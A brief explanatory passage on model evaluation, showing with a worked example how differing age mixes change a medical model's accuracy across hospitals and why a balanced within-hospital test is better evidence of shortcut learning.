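Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients under 65 and 75% of older ones, at every hospital. Its accuracy would be 85.5% at a first hospital, where 70% of patients are under 65, and 81% at a second, where only 40% are. Comparing patients of the same age would remove this difference. If accuracy still fell at the second hospital, the cause could be differences in severity or labelling. A balanced test within the first hospital is therefore usually better evidence of a shortcut than an external test alone.
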